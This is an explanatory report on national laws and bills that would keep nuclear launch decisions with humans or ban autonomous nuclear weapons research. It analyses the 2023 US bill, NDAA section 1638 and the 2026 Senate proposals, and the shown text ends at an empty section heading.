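# National laws requiring human approval for nuclear use, and bans on research into autonomous nuclear weapons

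## How nuclear use is ordered and what the two rules would change

A state with nuclear weapons can adopt two rules, without a treaty, to keep the decision to use them with humans. One is a human-approval law, which forbids using a nuclear weapon unless an identified person has decided to do so. The other is a ban on researching and developing autonomous nuclear weapons, meaning weapons or launch systems that could start an attack or choose a target without a human decision. Both ideas are recent and come mostly from the United States, where the armed forces are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their operations and the Pentagon is replacing much of the equipment through which a president would order a strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space,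 and a cost of $154 billion to maintain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034.

What either rule would change depends on the route that an order takes from the first warning to the explosion.

### From warning to detonation

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and carries out the order. In the United States, satellites first detect the heat of a missile launch in infrared. Ground radars then track the missiles, including radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that cover the polar routes. Before officers report an attack, they look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The Pentagon calls this dual phenomenology, and it should prevent a fault in one kind of sensor from being mistaken for an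 attack.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the next steps using an imagined Russian first strike. Officers first assess the warning in a conference call. If the evidence gets stronger, they convene a missile attack conference, which links the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces. Following a script, the other participants tell the president what the sensors show and which responses are available. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a case that holds prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command for an alternative.

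To order a strike, the president reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit" to prove their identity. The command center and Strategic Command then turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted text, and send it simultaneously by satellite, radio, and aircraft that trail long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must confirm and act together. Most US weapons also carry electronic locks, called permissive action links, which prevent arming without the right code. Commanders can recall bombers after takeoff, but they cannot recall or disable a land-based missile after launch.

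All this may have to happen very quickly. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority estimates that a long-range missile would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory, and that a missile from a submarine near the US coast would take perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, conferences and transmission all take part of that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

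### Launch on warning and sole authority

The 10-minute figure applies only if the president wants to retaliate before the attack lands. This is called launch on warning, which means ordering a nuclear response based on sensor evidence while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Hays distinguishes it from launch under attack, in which the president waits for the first detonations, and from riding out the attack, in which the president waits until it is over. The Congressional Research Service, however, appears to use "launch under attack" for a launch before most of the warheads have hit. US plans contain elements of all three options, and the US government deliberately does not disclose which it would prefer. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, US forces are always ready to launch promptly on warning of an incoming attack if the president authorizes it.

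Critics of prompt launch point to the false warnings the United States received during the Cold War and argue that a president without this option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already wait, that a president is unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack in today's conditions, and that keeping both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Both sides are debating a decision made by a human leader, so a law requiring human approval would leave launch on warning legal.

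The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, whether first or in retaliation. No general, cabinet member or vote of Congress can overrule that decision. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* links the president's sole authority and the emphasis on speed to the Cold War fear of a sudden Soviet attack. The Congressional Research Service treats this authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. If the authority comes from the Constitution, a president could object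 that Congress may not restrict it with a human approval law.

### Where machines already do the work

The warning system has used automation from the start, for jobs that human operators could not have done unaided. In the 1950s the SAGE air defense network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The first missile warning radars relied on automated signal processing to filter out clutter, and by the 1970s satellites automatically recognized infrared signatures to tell a missile's exhaust from the background.

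AI extends the same work and adds new tasks. In early warning, the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories against cluttered backgrounds, and developers are exploring software that merges data from many sensors and rejects false signals such as space debris or reflected sunlight. In planning, AI could draft and check operational plans, or simulate how an adversary would react to a given move. In communications, it could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than people can. Hays reports that Strategic Command has begun to explore such uses, but that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable whose participants took it as settled that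 AI is already present in parts of the system.

One panelist there argued that delay in responding to a possible escalation leaves room for diplomacy and second thoughts. Most military interest in AI is in removing that delay. But better software could also give the president more time to deliberate by making warnings clearer sooner, provided that nobody used the extra time to launch faster.

### What each rule reaches

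Set against the chain, the two rules touch surprisingly little of it.

| Step | What happens | Human approval law | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up missiles | No change | No change |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is under way | No change, even if software does the judging | No change, unless the software could itself trigger a launch |
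| Advice | Commanders present options | No change, even if software ranks them | No change |
| Decision | The president chooses whether and how to strike | A person must make the choice | No work on systems that would choose instead |
| Authentication | Codes prove who gave the order | No machine may issue a valid order of its own | No work on systems that could issue one |
| Transmission | The order goes out to the forces | No change, if a person gave the order | No change |
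| Execution | Crews launch and the weapon flies to its target | No change, if a person ordered the strike | No work on weapons that choose their own targets |

A human approval law would cover the decision to use nuclear weapons and the authentication of the order. American practice already complies on both, because the president makes the decision and confirms it with codes that belong to the president alone. The law would therefore not change what happens in a crisis now, but it would make the current practice harder to abandon. In its simplest form, it would still let a state replace missile crews with software that fires on a president's order, because a person would have made the decision. A legislature that also wanted people to carry out the launch would have to write that into the law.

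The research ban would restrict laboratory work and funding years before a weapon could be used. Without it, a state could fully comply with a human approval law while building and testing a system that could go into service once the law was repealed. The ban's scope is hard to define because software that recognizes targets or merges warning data has many uses, and a weapon that only steers itself after a human order may or may not count as autonomous.

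Arguments about nuclear launch often fail to separate who may decide, whether a human must decide, and how good the decision is. Sole authority concerns who may decide. Bills such as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 would limit the president's power to strike first without Congress, whether or not computers are involved. A human approval law would not settle who may decide, because the person need not be the president. If ground command centers fail, classified procedures can pass authority to a senior officer aboard an airborne command post. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. In both cases a person decides, but the prime minister does so in advance, without knowing the circumstances. Drafters would have to settle whether a decision made that early is enough, especially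 if a machine rather than a captain were to act on it.

How good the decision is depends on time, information and the freedom to say no. The usual terms for human control are of limited help in judging this. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, given in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon system cannot engage specific targets until an operator selects and authorizes them. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system does not wait for approval. "Meaningful human control" is stricter and requires that the person have the means to decide otherwise, but governments have never agreed on its content. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found little clarity on how states define any of these phrases.

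Hays argues that nominal human oversight often fails under time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output despite one's own doubts. He cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew decided to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 while working with a fast, automated combat system. Of the AI uses Hays rates as high-risk, a human approval law would forbid strikes that AI carries out without human authorization and nuclear retaliation set off by an automated trigger. It would still allow opaque threat assessments that leave less time to decide whether to launch on warning, and AI advice that leaders under pressure treat as authoritative.

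### Where the proposals came from

The call for a national commitment goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, urged Washington to affirm "clearly and publicly" that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China for similar commitments. The commission regarded the human-authorization requirement as existing policy, since a Pentagon handbook already required the president's explicit authorization. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and wanted AI to help with early warning, including by weeding out false detections.

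The commissioners expected an American statement to ease rivals' fear of a surprise attack launched by AI and to encourage matching pledges. They conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but thought them useful anyway, because a country confident that others were not building risky command systems would have less reason to build its own. They called the problem these pledges would address "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but their argument describes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so confidence in a rival's restraint would not change its choice. The commissioners also noted that a leadership that trusts machines more than its own officers to carry out a launch order might automate even if it feared no rival's system.

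The commission asked for a statement, and the Pentagon made one in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop". In 2023, four members of Congress went further and introduced a bill to ban nuclear launch by autonomous AI. IFLScience, a science news site, reported that the commission had suggested such a law, but the commission's text contains no call for legislation.

The research ban comes from a different source, Greene's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), which proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council lead negotiations among nuclear-armed states on an agreement to ban research and development of autonomous nuclear weapons. Greene considered two degrees of autonomy: a system that finds targets and fires on them without human approval, and one that fires by itself at a target a human has already entered. He knew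 of no existing example of either. A national ban would prohibit the same research and development within one country, whether or not other countries did the same.

### Reassurance, and reasons that do not depend on it

Reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that a state does not intend, or is unable, to do what the rival fears. The fear relevant to these rules is that a machine will launch a surprise attack or start a war by mistake. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), studied three earlier attempts by states to reassure one another without treaties, including Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear testing. Whether a rival believes such a gesture depends largely on what the rival can observe and what the state gives up to make it. A domestic law about how a secret command system works gives a rival little to observe.

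A state might still want the rules because they also bind its own future governments. The sponsors of the 2023 bill wanted to protect the launch process from "any future change in policy". Greene argues that the US military sees no need for autonomous nuclear weapons at present, partly because it does not see other powers building them. In his imagined 2050, Russia and China have fielded such systems and the Pentagon drops its old promise in response. An administration can let a Pentagon promise lapse in the next policy review, but it would have to persuade Congress to undo a statute.

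That is a benefit only if automation would be a mistake even after rivals had adopted it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it would be. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may see an automatic launch system as insurance, and Greene himself observes that states are reluctant to give up a possible military advantage. But such a system also endangers its owner, because an accidental launch invites retaliation against the owner's cities, whatever systems the other side has. A government that gives more weight to this danger has reason to adopt both rules even if its rivals do not, and would treat any reassurance to them as an added benefit.

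The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report warns of function creep, in which tools introduced to support decisions take on a larger role in making them without anyone approving the change. It recommends "firebreaks" that require new review, testing and authorization before a tool takes on a more sensitive job. A human approval law would put such a barrier only between a machine's recommendation and a valid order to launch. A research ban could stop some projects earlier, but neither rule would cover a warning or planning tool that gradually came to shape the president's choice but could not launch weapons itself.

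## The 2023 United States bill against autonomous nuclear launch

The members of Congress behind the 2023 bill wanted to turn a Pentagon promise into law. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which set out the Biden administration's nuclear strategy, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

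The sentence ends a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized launch, in which the Pentagon argues that US land-based missiles are not on a hair trigger, that several layers of control guard against a mistaken launch, and that US forces can absorb a first strike and so do not depend on launching under attack. The promise of human involvement is broad, since "informing" a decision covers warning and advice, and "executing" it covers the crews who launch. But the Pentagon did not list the critical actions or describe what the human must be able to do, so officials could automate a good deal without openly breaking the promise.

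### Whether the promise still stands in 2026

The Trump administration has not replaced the 2022 document. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the Pentagon chose this year to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a more formal Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, leads the review. The association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the new guidance would give more weight to tactical nuclear weapons in regional wars, and perhaps less to the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

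Newsbomb, a Greek news site relaying the *Washington Times*, reported that Colby does not regard the review as an overhaul on the scale of 2022, and that official policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons has not changed. The Pentagon had made no formal decisions when The Insider, a Russian outlet, relayed NBC's account of the plans in August. These accounts concern targets and types of weapon, and the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or restated the human-in-the-loop sentence this year. The sentence is probably still policy, though it comes from a document issued by an administration that has left office.

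Meanwhile the armed forces are using more AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. He was describing the analysis of large streams of data, which the 2022 sentence allows as long as a human stays involved. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as intelligence analysis and office work. Neither source suggests that anyone plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

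### Sponsors, findings and opinions

In April 2023 Democratic Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House with Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck. The House version had 21 Democratic and 5 Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation. Senator Ed Markey introduced a nearly identical Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, but no Republican senator sponsored it. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) counted the bill among a burst of AI measures in Congress that spring.

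Both versions open with nine findings, which give Congress's reasons but impose no requirements. Three of them show that the idea already had official support. They quote the 2022 sentence, the 2021 commission's recommendation, and a State Department declaration of February 2023 that urged all states to keep human control over nuclear decisions.

Other findings draw on ethics and the laws of war. The sponsors quote Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, which argued that robots lack the "compassion, empathy, mercy, and judgment" to treat people humanely. They also cite a treaty rule against any "placement" of weapons that would do excessive harm to civilians, but the rule fits awkwardly here because it comes from a protocol on mines and booby traps. The appeal to compassion is also limited, since a large nuclear strike would kill civilians on the same scale whoever ordered it.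 The findings do not mention that a machine might act on a false warning, which is a more practical reason to require a human decision.

The bill next sets out a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. In it, Congress would have declared that nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot properly comply with the laws of war, and that AI should not make "any decision" to launch. This opinion is broader than the ban that follows, which applies only to autonomous weapons systems.

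### The ban and its definitions

The binding part of the bill is a single sentence that would bar the government from spending funds "to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The ban covers both committing the government to pay (obligating funds) and paying (expending them). It applies to "any fiscal year", so Congress would not have to renew it annually.

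The ban covers only the "use" of autonomous systems to launch nuclear weapons. The bill's section heading refers to deploying nuclear weapons with such systems, but the ban itself does not mention deployment, research, testing or purchase. The bill would have required human approval for a launch, but its wording was too narrow to ban research as well.

The clause on targets would require a person to control the choice of target as well as the launch. Without it, the Pentagon could have let an autonomous weapon choose what to strike and asked an officer only to release it. Planning software that suggests targets to officers would probably remain legal, because it does not engage targets and is hard to describe as a weapons system.

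The bill takes its definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines it as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The bill fixes this definition as it stands on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not later narrow the ban by rewriting the directive.

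The definition fits a drone that searches for targets better than it fits a nuclear command system. Suppose a computer waits for signs that the national leadership is dead, then fires missiles at targets that officers chose years earlier. A government lawyer could argue that the ban does not apply because the computer engages those targets but does not select them. The sponsors could answer that deciding to fire at a listed target is a form of selection. Naming automatic retaliation in the bill would have settled the question.

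The bill defines "meaningful human control" to require human control of both the selection and engagement of targets and the "time, location, and manner of use". Including "time" makes this stricter than a rule that only requires a person to have made a decision. A president who switched on an automatic retaliation system in advance would have made a decision, but the machine would determine when to launch. The bill would forbid the system's use if it counted as an autonomous weapon.

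The definition is otherwise loose. It lists what a human must control but does not require that the person have reliable information, time to think or a real chance to refuse. A president who approved a computer's recommendation within a minute, without understanding the reasons for it, would comply. The bill also does not specify who the human must be, so it would not have changed the president's sole authority.

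The technology site Engadget reported in *US lawmakers introduce bill to prevent AI-controlled nuclear launches* that the bill would codify the Pentagon's policy. However, the policy as stated in 2022 covers actions that inform a president's decision, such as missile warning, which the bill does not.

### How a funding prohibition works

Congress usually restrains the armed forces by controlling their funding, because the Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. A spending ban takes effect through the Pentagon's budget staff, contracting officers and lawyers, who must be satisfied that Congress has made money available for a purpose before the Pentagon can pay for it. If a statute prohibits spending on that purpose, they should refuse to approve the payment. The launch itself might cost almost nothing, but a launch system needs staff, electricity,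 spare parts and contractors, and the ban would cover whatever the Pentagon spent on using it.

Officials who ignore such a ban could be prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act, which carries a penalty of up to two years in prison for federal employees who knowingly and willfully spend more than Congress has made available. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also applies the act to spending for forbidden purposes, reasoning that the amount available for them is zero. Agencies must report violations to the president and Congress, but only the Justice Department, which answers to the president, can prosecute. It appears never to have brought a criminal case under the act.

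A 2014 case shows what can happen when the executive branch breaches a funding ban. Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money to transfer prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay unless it notified certain committees at least 30 days ahead. The Obama administration sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without the required notice. It argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life and interfered with the president's constitutional duties. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had violated both the funding ban and the Antideficiency Act. No one was prosecuted, and the detainees stayed in Qatar.

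Courts offer little help because they usually require a plaintiff to have suffered a personal injury. On those grounds, a federal appeals court in 2000 dismissed a suit by members of Congress over President Clinton's air war in Yugoslavia. A full chamber of Congress might have a better case. Congress can also hold hearings, cut other funds or impeach, but these take weeks or months.

None of this could happen during a missile's flight, and a two-year prison term would hardly matter after a nuclear exchange. An officer ordered to hand the launch over to a machine might refuse the order as illegal, and the statute would give that officer stronger grounds for refusing than a policy document does. But no officer could refuse if the machine were already in control.

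A funding ban works mainly in peacetime, by keeping a dangerous system from ever being ready. The 2023 bill lacked this protection because it banned only use. A finished system could have been stored legally, and to use it in a crisis, a president would have needed only to ignore the law or find a lawyer willing to read it narrowly.

Congress never voted on the bill. The Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, 2023, and LegiScan records no later action on it. The House version went to the committees on Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct, since unpassed bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends. Most bills lapse this way, so its failure is poor evidence of how members would have voted. From 2024, Congress addressed the subject again in the annual defense policy law.

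### The objection that it repeats existing policy

The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 what the bill would have required, and no known American program would have violated it. A critic could fairly ask why Congress should pass such a bill. Vague definitions could also make lawyers hesitate over harmless automation, such as software that helps a missile hold its course.

The main reply is that a president can change policy alone, but not a statute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things Everyone Should Know About the Nuclear Posture Review* explains that a Nuclear Posture Review is a new president's chance to lay out a vision of nuclear policy, and it guides decisions only while it remains in place. For example, the first Trump administration proposed a nuclear-armed cruise missile for the Navy in its 2018 review, and the Biden administration canceled the program in its 2022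 review.

This reply is convincing but limited. It justifies a law about the launch decision, which both the policy and the bill cover, but the bill would have left a president free to drop the rest of the 2022 promise. It also assumes that some future president might want to automate that decision, which is speculative. Still, a ban is easier to pass before a program exists than after it has acquired a budget, contractors and supporters in Congress, so the lack of any such program is as much a reason to act early as a reason not to act.

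### The objection from the president's powers as commander in chief

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and presidents of both parties have held that Congress may not direct how they conduct a war. On this view, how to launch a nuclear weapon is part of conducting a war, and Congress cannot use its control of spending to take over a decision that the Constitution gives to the president. This objection to the bill is strongest if a president wants automatic retaliation in case of a surprise attack on Washington, because Congress would then be forbidding a method that the commander in chief considered essential to the country's defense.

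The reply begins with Congress's constitutional powers to appropriate money, raise armies, maintain a navy, and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress has used these powers during wars. In 1973 it cut off funds for combat in Indochina, and the American bombing of Cambodia stopped on the date Congress had set. In 2005 it banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees. President George W. Bush signed that ban but declared that he would interpret it consistently with his authority as commander in chief. A president could attach a similar reservation to a law on nuclear launch.

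Congress already legislates on nuclear forces in some detail. FedLexGraph's *Chapter 24*, an unofficial copy of part of the federal code, includes a requirement that the secretary of defense brief the defense committees every year on nuclear strategy, plans and options. The 2022 review mentions an independent study of the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command systems, which Congress had ordered by law. After the Biden administration canceled the naval cruise missile, Congress kept funding it and then required the Pentagon to build it. The Navy was acquiring the missile by August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. Since Congress could require a nuclear weapon that the administration had canceled, it can presumably also refuse to fund a way of launching one.

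The usual test for such conflicts comes from a 1952 Supreme Court case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit. The 2023 bill would have a good chance under that test because it left the president free to order any strike, at any time and against any target, through human crews. A bill that required Congress to approve a first strike would restrict the president's choice far more, so it is less certain to be constitutional.

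Automatic retaliation remains the difficult case, because the method of launching is hard to separate from the choice to launch. A court might never rule on the question, because people rarely have standing to sue. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department would more likely settle it while advising a president who wanted the system built.

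## United States law and draft law since 2024

After the 2023 bill lapsed, Congress returned to the subject in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year (FY) 2025. President Biden signed the act, an annual defense policy law, in December 2024. It contains a short section on AI and nuclear weapons that prohibits nothing but appears to be the only US statute that addresses human involvement in nuclear launches as the armed forces adopt AI. In 2026 several senators proposed bans, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its draft of the FY2027 act. Congress had not passed that act by early December 2026.

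### Section 1638 of the FY2025 act

U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* opens with a non-binding "sense of Congress" that encourages the use of AI. It lists three benefits of AI and machine learning: more secure strategic communications and early warning networks, more efficient planning that lowers the risk of collateral damage, and better modeling of how weapons work to help maintain the U.S. stockpile. Congress adds that the Pentagon should take "particular care" not to make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

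Congress then says in a one-sentence statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways AI might do so: by affecting how weapons function, by affecting how forces check that a message really comes from their commanders, or by eroding "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

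Congress did not define "positive human actions". In ordinary usage, a positive action is something a person does, not something a person fails to stop. If the president ordered a strike and software then fired the missiles unless an officer canceled within two minutes, the arrangement would go against the policy, because the launch would not need the officer to do anything. Congress thus endorsed what is usually called a human "in the loop", who must act before a launch can happen, rather than a human "on the loop", who can only intervene to stop it.

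However, the policy calls for human action only in carrying out the president's decision. Congress apparently assumed that the president would make the decision. The section therefore discourages the Pentagon from replacing missile crews with software that fires on a president's order, which a law requiring only human approval would not do. But nothing in it rules out a machine making the decision. A sympathetic reader could infer that a human must make it, since it would be odd to insist that people carry out the president's decisions while letting a machine make them. The section also omits the actions that inform a president's decision, which the Pentagon's 2022 promise covered.

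### Why "should not" creates no duty

Congress normally writes "shall" to command an official and "shall not" or "may not" to forbid something. "Should not" expresses a preference. Section 1638 also lacks the other parts of an enforceable rule. It names no official who must act, withholds no money, requires no report and sets no penalty. If the Pentagon built a launch system that needed no human action, it would depart from declared US policy but would not break this law.

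Courts are unlikely to read a duty into such language. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered a federal law, worded more strongly than section 1638, which declared that people with developmental disabilities have a right to appropriate treatment. The Court held that Congress had expressed a preference and had not created an enforceable right.

The section still has some uses. Because it is a statute, it remains in force even though the administration that made the 2022 promise has left office. Members of Congress can cite it when questioning officials about a program, and Pentagon lawyers can cite it when advising against one. A court might also consult it to interpret an ambiguous clause in another law.

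Descriptions of the section tend to overstate what it does. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by the advocacy group Encode, credits the section with "ensuring" that final authorization stays under human control. Encode campaigned for the section, working with the armed services committees of both chambers and leading a coalition that included former defense officials and arms control experts. It names Representative Sara Jacobs and the sponsors of the 2023 bill, Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, among the section's champions in Congress. Encode's claim that there had previously been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems is plausible, but the section is a statement of policy, not the ban that the sponsors wanted in 2023.

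The FY2026 NDAA, signed on December 18, 2025, does not seem to have turned that statement into a ban, since senators of both parties were still treating a ban on nuclear launch by AI as something new in 2026. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes the act as the most comprehensive NDAA for AI up to then, but it is unclear whether it made any smaller change to nuclear command and control.

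### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first of the year's main proposals in March. Her AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. It would also restrict surveillance of people in the United States and the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons. According to her office's fact sheet, *AI Guardrails Act*, the nuclear clause is meant to keep the launch decision "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines", which would preserve the president's sole authority as well as exclude computers.

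Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on June 2 with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656. Under her bill, the Pentagon "may not" use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute its launch or detonation. The limit on targeting is the most unusual part. Targeting takes place largely in peacetime, when planners assign weapons to sites and build the options a president would later see, so this clause would affect daily staff work that a ban on machine launch would not.

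Her bill would also set up an approval process for "high-consequence" uses of AI. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to certify in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failure modes and given operators a way to shut it off. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress at least 15 days before first deploying it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called the bill "ambitious" because of this broad framework.

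The list of uses that need approval includes nuclear targeting and launch, which the bill bans a few pages later. The better reading is that the ban still applies, because the approval clause only says that an official may not approve a use unless certain conditions are met. It doesn't authorize any use. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the ban must be narrower than it looks, since Congress would not set conditions for approving something it had forbidden. The sponsors could have avoided this argument by removing nuclear launch from the list.

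Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, or HALO Act, on June 8. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, the bill would require meaningful human control over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and set new standards for their design and testing. It would regulate lethal weapons in general, including a nuclear missile that chose its own target, but a command-center computer that issued launch orders might not count as a weapon.

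The most important bill came the same day from Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on its Armed Services Committee. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI under continuous human oversight. It would also forbid the secretary of defense to use either one "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon".

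### Banning the decision or banning its execution

These bills would prohibit different acts. Coons and Reed would bar a machine from deciding to launch, while Slotkin and Gillibrand would bar AI from executing the launch. A system could decide on a launch without executing it, or execute a launch that a person had decided on.

In one scenario, an AI program concludes that an attack is under way and sends a valid launch order, and human crews turn their keys, believing the order came from the president. The Coons-Reed bill would plainly forbid this. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills would forbid it only if sending the order counts as part of executing the launch, which is arguable.

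In the other case, the president decides to order a strike, and AI software at the missile base checks the order and fires without a crew. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills would forbid this, but the Coons-Reed bill would not.

The first system is far more dangerous because it could start a nuclear war that no human had chosen, so a ban on machine decisions is the more important of the two bans. But human crews can notice that an order makes no sense, or hesitate long enough for someone to correct a mistake, and this check disappears if software carries out the order. To prevent both systems, a legislature would have to name both acts, and none of these bills clearly does so.

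### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the FY2027 NDAA on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely tracks the Coons-Reed bill and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. Inclusion in the NDAA gave the ban a far better chance of passing than the 2023 bill had, because a stand-alone bill can die in committee, while Congress has passed the NDAA every year for decades.

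The draft would forbid the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee added detonation to the Coons-Reed wording, which matters for weapons that travel for some time before they explode. It did not take up Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The full bill was reported to the Senate on June 15 as *Senate Bill 4784*. The nuclear clause is probably in section 1647, which has the same title as the main section of the Coons-Reed bill.

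The surrounding provisions support military AI. The committee repeats the call to "maximize uses" of it and largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The draft would also write into law the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has long lacked a clear definition. The committee tries to define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that such systems work as intended, though the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

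In a law that told the Pentagon to use as much AI as practicable, lawyers would probably read the ban in the nuclear clause as a narrow exception that applies only where a machine itself makes the choice to launch. Software for warning, planning and communications would remain legal, and the general policy would support its use.

### Waivers and exceptions

All the 2026 bills with a known nuclear clause are stricter on nuclear weapons than on other weapons. Slotkin's bill would let the secretary of defense waive its limits on autonomous lethal force for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary national security circumstances existed and that the system made no more errors than trained human operators in the same conditions. The waiver would not cover nuclear launch, where the error comparison would be hard to make anyway because nobody has a record of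 human launch decisions from which to calculate an error rate.

Gillibrand's bill likewise exempts several kinds of autonomous weapons, such as systems that defend a base against a mass attack, and lets the Pentagon ask Congress to approve others. None of these exemptions lifts the nuclear ban. A separate clause limits the ban by protecting the use of AI for cybersecurity and "information assurance", including in weapons systems, so the Pentagon could use AI to look for intruders in the nuclear command network.

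The Coons-Reed bill lists ten exceptions to its general policy and review process. One covers weapons that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary finds them safer than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objects within 30 days. The exceptions do not apply to the bill's prohibitions, but the prohibitions begin with a proviso, "Except as may be provided in another statute". The proviso matters little for future statutes, since a later Congress can always change the law. The greater risk is that a president's lawyers might find permission in an existing statute that grants broad authority over nuclear forces without mentioning AI. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's ban as categorical, which would be accurate only if the committee dropped the proviso or if no other statute provides such permission.

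### Who would have to obey

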